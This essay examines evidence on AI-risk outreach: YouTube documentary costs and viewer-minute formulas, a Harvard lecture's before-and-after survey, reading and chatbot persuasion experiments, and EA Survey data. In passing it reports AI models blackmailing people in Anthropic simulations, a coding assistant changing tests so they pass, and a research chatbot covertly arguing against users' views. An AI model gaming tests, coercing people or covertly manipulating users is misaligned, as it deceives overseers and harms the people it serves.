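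## YouTube videos and the price of a minute of attention

In July 2025 the career advice charity 80,000 Hours launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel of long documentaries about advanced AI and its dangers. Its first film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, dramatises the *AI 2027* scenario. The second, *If You Remember One AI Disaster, Make It This One*, came out that October and explains how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok ended up calling itself "MechaHitler". In its announcement, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the team said it started with a story because people might watch one without knowing or trusting the makers. It thought a film called something like "Why AI might pose an existential risk" would need more trust. One reader had the opposite intuition, that a set of specific predictions requires more trust than an argument whose assumptions are laid out.

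The team had expected the first film to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million.

| | First film (AI 2027) | Second film (MechaHitler) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
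| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The second film's totals give $0.42 an hour, a small discrepancy. The value of staff time matters more. In September 2025 the channel's host, Aric Floyd, had put the first film's total cost at $126,000, or $0.09 an hour.

Views of the first film lasted about nine and a half minutes on average. That could mean most people left around then, or that a minority watched to the end while the rest clicked away almost at once. These two audiences would get different things from the film, especially since the team thinks much of its emotional weight is in the ending.

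The film reached people beyond the charity's existing followers. 80,000 Hours promoted it in a newsletter to 500,000 people, who can account for only a small part of its 8.9 million views. People also became more likely to click on the film over time, and the team concluded that the viewers YouTube found liked it even more than the early viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter. But YouTube's ranking system could also explain this pattern. If it shows the film to people who resemble those who have already clicked on it, many later viewers may be new to 80,000 Hours but already often watch videos about AI going wrong.

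Of the people who rated the first film, 97.3% liked it. Some commenters called it alarmist or too speculative, or objected that language models only predict text and can't become superintelligent. Critics on the EA Forum questioned how faithfully the film conveyed its ideas, which suggests that even a long film can leave out important parts of an idea. One thought the film didn't make an argument, and another thought viewers might not realise how much *AI 2027* depends on its authors' own guesses.

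The third film, released in 2026, made a full argument for the danger of losing control of AI, using Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One viewer thought it might be too technical for a general audience, and another couldn't tell why its fictional AI behaved as it did.

### What is an hour of watching worth?

An hour of viewing cost only eleven cents, but the 80,000 Hours team thought it could reasonably be worth anything from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour spent reading the charity's website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people the charity most wants to reach, and they may be less engaged. On the other hand, most of them would probably not have found 80,000 Hours any other way.

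If an hour of viewing is worth a third of an hour of reading, the first film cost about $0.34 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. If it is worth 1/300, the cost was about $34. The reported cost of the second film gives a range of $1.17 to $117. The team said that even the least favourable assumption left the cost towards the lower end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile in its other programmes.

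That may be a sensible basis for continuing the channel, but it is little evidence of persuasion. The two films' costs per hour differ by less than a factor of four, while the estimates of what an hour is worth differ by a factor of 100, so more careful accounting would hardly narrow the range. The comparison also does not measure how often an hour on the website changes anyone's mind.

The team said in December 2025 that it lacked good data on who was watching and on whether the films changed anyone's behaviour. It also wanted viewers to act on what they had learned, but wasn't sure how. *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, the post launching the second film, had already listed the value of each view and the targeting of the team's preferred audience as work still to do. A reader who works on animal advocacy asked what the team was evaluating for. Chana Messinger, who leads the team,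 replied that "we don't know how much impact we're having" and that she hoped to have a clearer answer within the next quarter or two.

The team's 2026 publications mostly report growth. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), from March, reports that the second film had passed three million views and the video team had doubled to four people, but doesn't measure the films' effect on viewers. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), a job advert from April, reports more than ten million views for the first film, more than one million for each of the three, and a Webby award. It also lists "running viewer research" among the tasks for weeks when Floyd needs less help, but Messinger's forum comments up to late October 2026 contain no results from such research.

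### A formula for comparing channels

Other people had already tried to compare AI in Context with its rivals. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, set out to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, and began with videos because data on them were the easiest to get. Both are involved with Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects, including videos. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, a minute of watching weighted by three judgements:

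**Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment**

Multiplying a video's views by its length and the average share watched gives the raw number of minutes people spent watching. When creators did not send their own data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video.

The audience score measures how much it matters who is watching. An average person counts as 1, and most channels should score between 1 and 10, though an audience of only the US president might score a billion. Abramovitch later mentioned income as a rough guide, which would put the average American at about 7.

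Fidelity compares a video with the average video by Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If you would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles's, the other video scores 1/4. The score covers both how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is, so fidelity here means more than how closely the audience's idea matches the author's.

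Alignment measures how far the evaluator agrees with the message, on a scale from −1 to 1. If an evaluator most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and thinks a call to pause AI is half as valuable, they would give a video calling for a pause a score of 0.5. A video urging the opposite of what the evaluator wants would score −1.

Miles's channel shows how the formula works. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that people had watched it for 31.6 million minutes and that it had cost $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million in total. That is 31.6 minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality. They gave his audience a score of 12. His fidelity is 1 by definition, and his overall quality score of 12 implies that his alignment is also 1. Multiplying 31.6 by 12 gives about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

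They concluded that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 such minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the average global income to watch videos would buy ten minutes per dollar, and paying YouTube to promote an existing video would buy about eight. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about eight, or 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience. By this measure, Miles does about 16 times better than the Super Bowl. In plain minutes he does only four times better, and the rest of his lead comes from the score for his audience.

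Abramovitch based that score on asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and says that all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. This is the closest the estimate comes to evidence of conversion, and a career is a much bigger change than a slightly higher answer in a survey. But Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, or at a local social event, and the other four already worked in AI safety. Surveys of how people joined the movement have a similar problem, since they leave out everyone who watched and was not persuaded. Miles may also have come to mind first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber.

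A reader of Chen and Abramovitch's version in Manifund's newsletter suggested using Anthropic's videos as the reference instead. That would multiply every channel's fidelity score by the same factor, so the ranking would not change.

Abramovitch and Chen found that the most cost-effective channels were those that earned money and those that made well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes, rather than long podcasts or short clips. But one of the two money-making channels they named, Cognitive Revolution, is a podcast. Abramovitch and Chen subtracted its revenue of about $500,000 from its costs of about $750,000, which tripled its minutes per dollar. Its high ranking may therefore reflect its appeal to sponsors rather than the length of its episodes. When a reader questioned the finding, Abramovitch called it a very weak claim based on too small a sample, and guessed that a new creator would get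 about as many minutes from short clips as from podcasts.

Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* nevertheless used the estimate to argue for funding. It proposed paying 20 people to make videos for three months, on the grounds that each dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes. Mox calls this "attention arbitrage", a fair name because the figure measures attention. Abramovitch and Chen themselves wrote that their post should not cause large shifts in funding.

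### How easily the ranking changes

Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000, and that people had watched his own channel for 46.4 million minutes. He estimated another 97.3 million minutes for his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. Using those figures and the same quality score, he would produce about 5,700 adjusted minutes per dollar, 15 times the original result. But Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's time. At that cost, the result falls to about 1,700 adjusted minutes per dollar. Neither estimate includes what Computerphile spent on the videos.

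The sharpest dispute was over Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips. He was posting about one short clip a day, most of them taken from other people's interviews. Trazzi said that the estimate of his viewer-minutes was too low by a factor of ten, and that the clips had cost $8,000 (four weeks of funded work at $2,000 a week), not $24,000. These corrections raised the estimate for the clips from 18 minutes per dollar to 389.

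Abramovitch replied that the cost should be higher, at $26,000. Trazzi had been making clips for 13 weeks, and Abramovitch had counted unpaid time for every creator because otherwise creators could improve their score by not paying themselves. Abramovitch had also asked Trazzi for the number of minutes but received only views, so Abramovitch estimated the minutes from the average length of a clip. Trazzi then accepted the $26,000 for the sake of argument and supplied a full count of 4.15 million minutes, which gives 160 minutes per dollar.

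Trazzi at first described both the 18 and the 389 as quality-adjusted, but later treated the 18 as plain viewer-minutes. On the later reading, the result still depends on whose quality score is used. Abramovitch and Chen scored the clips 0.1 overall, while Trazzi's score was about 1.

| Inputs | Plain minutes per dollar | Adjusted, with a quality score of 0.1 | Adjusted, with a quality score of 1 |
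|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, cost $24,000 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction, cost $8,000 | 389 | 39 | 389 |
| Full count of minutes, cost $26,000 | 160 | 16 | 160 |

Even when both sides use the same minutes and the same cost, one rates the clips as highly as a good YouTube channel and the other rates them about ten times worse. Abramovitch defended the low score by saying that clips of other people's podcasts don't convey a message well and that short videos have a far less valuable audience. Trazzi answered that most of the watching time came from clips longer than a minute, that 88% of the viewers were over 25, and that more than half lived in high-income countries. Those figures are relevant to the audience score but don't show what viewers understood. Trazzi originally gave the clips 0.9 for fidelity, then halved it after a reader doubted that people scrolling through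 TikTok take in much. Neither side had asked viewers what they had learned.

The choice of minutes as the unit also matters. One reader would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour-long video, even though the hour-long video would get more minutes (240 million against 200 million). Abramovitch might have agreed, but would prefer the hour-long video if five or six million people watched it. Another reader, Michael Dickens, suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first, so he ranked ten channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, compared with 36 for AI in Context and 7 for Miles. When Dickens gave views and minutes equal weight by taking their geometric mean, AI in Context came first and the clips fell to fifth.

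### Do short clips change what people do?

Drew Spartz, who makes longer videos for the channel AI Species, decided against short ones because their creators "famously have very little ability to influence their audience" and struggle to get people to buy a product or join an online group, let alone a protest. Spartz's main evidence is what advertisers pay. Advertising on long YouTube videos brings in roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views, and sponsorship brings in five to ten times as much. Spartz estimates that views of short videos are worth 10 to 100 times less.

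But those prices are per view, and a view of a long video lasts much longer. If it lasts ten minutes and a view of a short clip lasts 20 seconds, an advertiser who pays 30 times as much for the long view is paying the same price per minute. Only the upper part of Spartz's range would suggest that a minute of short video has less influence. Advertisers also care about how much money viewers have to spend, which has little to do with whether an argument about AI would persuade those viewers.

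Spartz also pointed out that many people in AI safety credit Miles, who makes long videos, with bringing them into the field. This is better evidence because it concerns something people did. But Miles has had about ten years to influence careers. Trazzi had been posting daily clips for three months when the dispute began, which is hardly long enough for a viewer to discover AI safety and find a job in it.

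The opposing view is that short clips bring people to longer material. One forum user would rather see Trazzi's clips get 20 million views of 25 seconds each than see Cognitive Revolution get 500,000 views of half an hour each, even though the podcast would collect nearly twice as many minutes. The user thought that many of the podcast's listeners were already taking action or just enjoyed the show, while a clip might be the only thing about AI safety that a TikTok viewer ever sees. The viewer would also get more videos of the same kind after watching it. This argument is about newcomers, whom the formula does not count separately.

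*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) describes a funnel in which clips introduce the subject, longer videos get people to act, and technical podcasts inform those already in the field. Trazzi thinks people need to encounter the arguments many times, and gives his own experience of *AI 2027* as an example. He heard an interview with its authors, read the scenario, watched two films about it and then edited clips from more interviews, understanding a little more each time. But Trazzi already worked in this area and had good reason to keep going.

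Hardly anyone has measured how many viewers go on from short clips to longer material. Trazzi's most-watched clip had 1.4 million views, and TikTok's figures suggest that about 217,000 people watched all of it and 11,000 began to follow the account. Fewer than one viewer in 100 therefore became a follower, and following a TikTok account is a much smaller step than watching a half-hour film. AI in Context prepares shorter cuts of its films for other platforms, yet only 4% of the first film's traffic came from outside YouTube, and 1.1% of the second's. Clips on TikTok or Instagram therefore sent few people directly to the films, though some viewers may have searched for them on YouTube later.

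Trazzi proposes counting what viewers do. In May 2025 the small channel Siliconversations released a video about emailing politicians, with a link to a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Trazzi believes that a video ControlAI made with the much larger channel Rational Animations produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views. The likely reason is that Siliconversations spent the whole video asking viewers to write to politicians, instead of explaining AI risk and leaving a link underneath.

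If so, a clear request may matter more than a big audience. The emails are also more useful to a campaign as a measure than viewer-minutes, because sending them took effort. But they don't show that the video changed anyone's opinion, since the senders may have been worried about AI before watching. Trazzi also recognises that counting immediate actions would undervalue a video that starts someone on a career change lasting years.

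### Why a minute watched is not a mind changed

Suppose two films each get a million views averaging ten minutes, at the same cost and with the same scores for audience, fidelity and alignment. The first film's viewers are all newcumers, and one in 100 comes to think that AI could cause human extinction. The second film's viewers already thought so. The formula rates the films equally, although the first converted 10,000 people and the second nobody. The second would even score higher if its viewers were richer or worked in technology. The alignment score doesn't correct for this, because it measures whether the evaluator likes the message, not whether the audience came to accept it, so a film that put most of its viewers off could still score 1 on alignment.

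Martin Percy, who directs interactive films, made a similar objection. YouTube gives creators no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs, so Percy thought the estimate should be called a cost per view. Percy may have a stake in this, since his own films put questions to the audience, but his objection holds whether or not interactive films solve the problem.

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory has tried to add persuasion to the calculation. Barten multiplied the estimated audience for the Observatory's work in newspapers and other media by 22%, the average rate of lasting changes of mind in its surveys, and estimated that about 1.8 million people had been converted. This is the right quantity to estimate, but the surveys had no control group and paid people to read or watch the whole item, whereas most of the audience figures come from newspaper circulation,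 which includes people who never opened the article. Applying the same percentage to AI in Context's ten million views would be no more reliable, because YouTube viewers chose to click and most of them left well before the end.

As a more modest improvement, Dickens suggested giving less credit for views from people who already subscribe to the channel. YouTube gives creators that information, so reporting it would take almost no effort. But this adjustment would miss much of the overlap between channels' audiences, since Trazzi's impression is that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels that make them. For example, someone who finds AI in Context after three years of watching Miles would count as a new viewer.

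## A public lecture and other longer arguments

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to the Harvard Science Center to hear why advanced AI might kill everyone. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The event lasted more than six times as long as the average viewer spent watching AI in Context's first film.

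The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, shows how much argument fits into an hour-long lecture. Soares began with a story about mad scientists who breed intelligent razor crabs and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons. He said people might laugh at first, but should worry before the crabs start winning gold medals in mathematics, as language models already had. The crabs would make a good meme, but Soares went on to explain the serious point behind them. He said engineers train AI systems without designing their inner workings, and the training rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want. Evolution gave humans sexual desire as a stand-in for having children, and humans invented contraception, which lets them satisfy the desire without having children. Similarly, a coding assistant asked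 to fix a faulty program may instead change the tests so that they pass.

Soares also said that many people take the book's six-word title to mean that humanity is doomed, although its first word is "If". In an hour-long lecture, he had time to correct that misreading.

The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Because of that condition, someone could answer 90% and still expect governments to prevent the disaster. Other questions asked how confident people were in their estimate and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority.

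Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the 89 people who completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because the middle answer ranges were 20 points wide, so the median could move only in large jumps. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

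### Did newcomers move most?

After the event, people also reported how much they had previously heard about the argument that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

| Heard before the event | People | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
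| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

Kestin and Soares conclude that an event like this can change how people, particularly newcomers, see the risk. Only one person had heard nothing at all before, so the claim about newcomers rests mainly on the 15 who had heard a little. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates, by an average of 20 points, which is one step on the scale. The person who had heard nothing is included in the last row, and their estimate must have risen for the totals to add up.

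With groups this small, the difference between +12 and +10 could easily be chance. People who had heard a moderate amount were less likely to raise their estimates, but those who did raised them further, by at least 27 points on average. Both groups differ more clearly from the people who had heard a great deal. The fall among experts comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares call it tentative.

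Newcomers to an idea have heard little about it, but they must also not already hold it. Familiarity had no significant relationship with people's first estimates of the chance of extinction, so those who had heard a little probably also started at around 50%. When AI specialists were asked a similar question in 2023, their median answer was 5%. If a retired engineer arrives thinking that extinction is as likely as not and leaves thinking it more likely than not, the lecture has reinforced a concern the engineer already had.

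The question about global priorities gave a similar result. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, rose from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards, a gain of about two people. The number who agreed strongly rose by about 11 people. In other surveys, 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 agreed with the same statement.

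The audience for this Wednesday evening lecture had chosen to attend. The organisers advertised it mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. Harvard University's announcement asked how a machine superintelligence could "wipe out our entire species", so anyone who thought the question was silly could stay away.

A subtler problem is that attendees rated their earlier familiarity after the talk. An hour of new arguments can show people how little they knew, so those who learned most may have rated their earlier knowledge lowest. That could produce the pattern in the table even if everyone had arrived equally well informed. Asking the question before the talk would have avoided this.

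Forty people completed only the first survey, and 24 completed only the second. Some of the 40 may have left early because the talk did not impress them. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

As with the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the lack of a control group makes it hard to tell how much of the rise reflects a real change of mind. Soares also ran the survey, and people could guess which answer he hoped for. Anonymity reduces the pressure to give that answer but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that beliefs really changed. But people swayed by a good speaker would probably feel more confident too.

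People who know less about a subject may still be easier to persuade, as Geniole suspected was the case with vaccine memes. But the reading experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests that unfamiliarity is not enough. Of its 111 AI experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Many of the experts were therefore new to the arguments, although not to AI. After reading a short passage, they became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically reliable. They responded in much the same way to a vivid story of near-future danger as to the WIRED article that left out extinction.

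Only 87 experts reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read. Even so, someone who has built AI systems for ten years may have firm opinions about whether they are dangerous without knowing the terms safety researchers use, while a layperson at a public lecture may have no firm opinions and not know the terms either.

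### Eight pages of warnings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* was mainly about wording, but it also tested longer reading. In 2026 Betty Li Hou of New York University and three colleagues gave 100 Americans seven or eight pages of warnings about AI. The pages came from a paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Another 800 people read neutral articles of similar length about language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products.

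Participants answered three comprehension questions after each article, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine right. They also excluded people who had a computing degree or had taken a course on AI. Of the 100 people who read the warnings, 97 remained in the analysis, so the exclusions can hardly have affected that group's result. The table compares this group's changes with those of the four groups that read neutral articles.

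| Average on a five-point scale | Change after the warnings | Change after neutral articles |
|---|---|---|
| How good AI is for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Faith in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

Among people who read the warnings, the average in the first row fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and the average in the second fell from 2.17 to 1.85. For this group, Hou and colleagues tested only whether answers changed between the two surveys, and found very strong evidence that these two did. The effects look larger when compared with the neutral groups, whose answers moved slightly in the other direction. On both measures, people who read the warnings ended up about half a point lower than they probably would have otherwise.

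The third row, on fear of losing control, is the closest to extinction risk, and Hou and colleagues found the change there inconclusive. Agreement fell in every group between the two surveys, presumably because the later statements were harder to accept. The first survey included mild statements, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while the second asked whether humans might become unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell least among people who had read the eight pages of warnings, and theirs was between 0.15 and 0.61 points higher than the neutral groups' changes would predict. Without the neutral groups for comparison, the surveys would suggest that the warnings did not increase the fear of losing control, or even reduced it slightly.

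Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The wide range also suggests that the subject of the neutral article mattered, since agreement fell most among people who had read about recommendation systems. Still, the comparison shows how a control group can reveal an effect that a before-and-after survey would miss. Because there was no control group at Harvard, the effect measured there could be too high or too low.

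The experiment shows that a long text can change opinions among people who read and understand it. Each participant was paid $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, which gave them a reason to keep reading that people online do not have. Participants also took the second survey immediately after reading, and it had no questions about extinction itself.

### One conversation and eight weeks of hints

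Supporters of memes can reply that a lecture should be compared with hundreds of posts rather than one, because the posts' small effects could add up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the nearest test, though it studied AI chatbots. It compared brief, repeated persuasion with a single open attempt.

The researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned people to three groups. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). At most once per conversation, it could add a sentence or two when the conversation touched on something like jobs or taxes. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end of eight weeks, one of these two groups had a single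 conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point fall to a 3.7-point rise.

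This is closer to conversion than most of what happened at Harvard, because the chatbot argued against what people already thought. The open chatbot also changed people's views even though they rated it far more likely to be trying to persuade them than the chatbot that talked about autumn.

The group saw few hints over the eight weeks. After five weeks, only a third of them had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group never encountered the subject. On average, the chatbot argued its case in only 1.2 conversations per person. The experiment shows how hard it is to deliver a message to people who are busy with something else, but it is weak evidence about what hundreds of exposures would do.

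Low exposure explains only part of the gap. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never received an argument, the effect doubled to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest (1.87 against 0.78), but were no more persuaded. This is some evidence against the idea that brief exposures add up, although about one extra argument is much less exposure than a year of memes.

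Word count doesn't obviously explain the difference either. A hint was typically 54 words long, and people who received any got just under three on average, or roughly 150 words in total. The open conversation typically contained 212 words about basic income, less than one and a half times as many, but had about five times the effect. Perhaps it helped that the words came all at once, or that the chatbot could answer objections.

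The timing may also have favored the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some people had received their last hint weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but did not run it, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. In an earlier test on the same platform, the chatbot defended social media in conversations that people had been paid to start. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, but only 0.03 remained about nine weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.06, less than twice the effect of the hints.

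A chatbot that slips a remark about basic income into a discussion of household budgets is also a poor substitute for a meme. People share memes because they are funny or striking, and may get them from a friend, whereas the chatbot's hints had to be easy to overlook. Many Americans are unfamiliar with basic income, but they can judge it from what they know about money and work. That knowledge is of little help in judging whether AI could cause extinction. The open conversation also differed from a lecture, because a chatbot can reply to one person's doubts, while Soares had to speak to a whole hall.

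### How much does length matter?

None of these studies compares a long argument with a meme, and comparisons across studies show no clear advantage for longer arguments. The hour-long lecture at Harvard raised its audience's average estimate of AI risk by 6.4 points, and the Existential Risk Observatory's short clips and articles raised their audience's by 6.8. Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and Hou's eight pages moved two other opinions by about half a point. If the scales were equivalent, Hou's text would have had only about twice the effect of the headlines, despite being many times longer.

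The Harvard and Observatory results are not directly comparable. Unlike the Harvard audience, the Observatory's participants had not chosen the subject, and they started with much lower estimates and answered different questions. The existing figures do not rule out that a lecture would do much better than a clip with the same audience.

A longer event also gives the other side time to speak. At Harvard, Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, but no second guest was there to defend them. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records an audience vote on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Before the debate, 67% of the audience thought it did, and after the long discussion support was three points lower. The vote had no control group, and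 a net change of three points could hide larger movements in both directions.

People who examine the arguments closely can still disagree widely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. More time with the arguments probably wouldn't turn many of those sceptics into supporters.

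An organiser has to consider how many people a format reaches as well as how much it affects each of them. The first shoggoth drawing had about 70,800 views after two months. If each view was a different person, converting one viewer in 393 would have matched a lecture that converted everyone in a hall of 180.

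## How people who joined say they arrived

Nobody knows how many of the first people who saw the shoggoth meme went on to worry about AI, but researchers can ask people who joined a movement how they got there. The EA Survey has asked this since 2014, and its latest results are from 2024. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan, February 2026) summarised more of those results, and a reader asked why there had been no survey in 2025.

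Respondents chose one place where they had first heard of effective altruism.

| First heard of effective altruism through | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Personal contact | 17.9% |
| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% |
| Book, article or blog post | 12.7% |
| Astral Codex Ten, a blog with its own category | 8.4% |
| Local or university group | about 8% |

Videos other than TED talks introduced only 2% of the men and 0.4% of the women. Facebook has become less important since the survey's early years. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 How People Get Involved in EA* gives more detail about people in the 2020 round who chose "Other" and wrote in an answer. Of 167 such people, roughly 20% mentioned social media (about 33 people in a survey of just over 2,000). Another 17 mentioned YouTube, and nine of those named two French channels, Mr. Phi and Science4All.

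Memes look like a minor route into the movement on these figures, though the shares depend on who hears about the survey. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share who first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours falls from 15.8% to 11.5%. Leaving out people who reached the survey through Astral Codex Ten cuts that blog's share from 8.4% to 4.6%. Advertising the survey through a channel therefore raises that channel's share. This does little to raise the share for memes, since social media and meme groups together supplied only 2.9% of respondents in 2020.

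### What counts as outreach

Rethink Priorities also read 1,196 written answers to see whether anyone had been trying to spread the idea. It classed 31.2% as active outreach, such as an advertisement, a student group or a podcast interview with a prominent member. Another 24% were passive outreach, in which people came across something supporters had made but weren't promoting at the time, such as a website found by searching for "effective careers". The other 44.8% involved neither; for example, the person had heard from a friend or read a news article by an outsider.

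More than half of these people therefore arrived through something supporters had made or done. Some of the other 44.8% may also have joined because of outreach, but indirectly. Suppose an advertisement leads Anna to 80,000 Hours, and she tells her brother about it. Anna is counted under active outreach and her brother under neither category, although he heard of effective altruism only because of the advertisement.

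Memes are hard to place in this scheme. If a supporter draws a cartoon about comparing charities and a friend shares it on Facebook, one respondent might write "a friend told me" and another "Facebook". The researchers acknowledge that many answers were ambiguous or mentioned several influences.

### What committed members credit

In a separate question, respondents could select any number of factors that had been important for getting involved. The table compares highly engaged people, who rated their own engagement at 4 or 5 out of 5, with everyone else. Someone at 4 might have been to a conference or applied for career coaching, while someone at 5 might work for an effective altruist organisation.

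| Important for getting involved | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Personal contact | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| Effective altruism group | 40.5% | 19% |
| Book | 36.1% | 18.3% |
| GiveWell | 30.9% | 38.2% |
| Podcast | 22.8% | 16.5% |

The gap for personal contact is 34 percentage points, but highly engaged people were only four points more likely to have first heard of effective altruism that way (19.9% against 15.6%). For people who become committed, friends may therefore matter more after the introduction than during it. If so, a cartoon could introduce someone to effective altruism, but that person might still need someone to talk to, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's fidelity model would predict.

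The gap could also arise because people meet more effective altruists after they commit. Someone who takes a job at an effective altruist charity, for example, may later remember the people they met there as the reason they got involved. The same could be true of books, since committed members have more reason to read them. The gap is reversed for GiveWell, perhaps because people can use its charity recommendations without joining anything.

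Still, people don't simply credit whatever they have come across. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss pointed out that in the previous round, more members had read a book on effective altruism than had attended a local group, but more credited groups than books.

### The people who are missing

Everyone in these tables had some interest in effective altruism and filled in a long survey about it. Rethink Priorities warned in *How many people have heard of effective altruism* that research on committed members suffers from survivorship bias, because it leaves out people who heard of the idea and lost interest.

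Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a series of surveys of American adults, shows how large the missing group could be. In the first wave, in 2024, an estimated 12% of adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism. But 8% would claim the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. They therefore asked people who said they understood effective altruism to explain it, and used the answers to estimate that 1–2% of adults had probably heard of it and fewer than 1% could describe it clearly. Rethink Priorities found much the same when it surveyed about 5,600 adults in early 2025.

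One per cent of American adults is more than 2.5 million people, while roughly 1,850 people answered the 2024 EA Survey's questions about causes. Many supporters don't take the survey, but nearly everyone who has heard of effective altruism must never have got involved.

The April 2022 survey put clear awareness higher, at 2.6%, but awareness may not have fallen since then. The earlier survey let people try to explain the term even if they admitted they didn't really know what it meant, and the researchers thought its estimates were probably too high.

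In the 2022 survey, the median age of Americans who had heard of effective altruism was 37, while the median age of American members was 27. Adults under 25 were, if anything, slightly less likely to have heard of it than those aged 25 to 44. Young people who hear about effective altruism therefore seem more likely to join, since greater awareness alone doesn't explain why members are younger.

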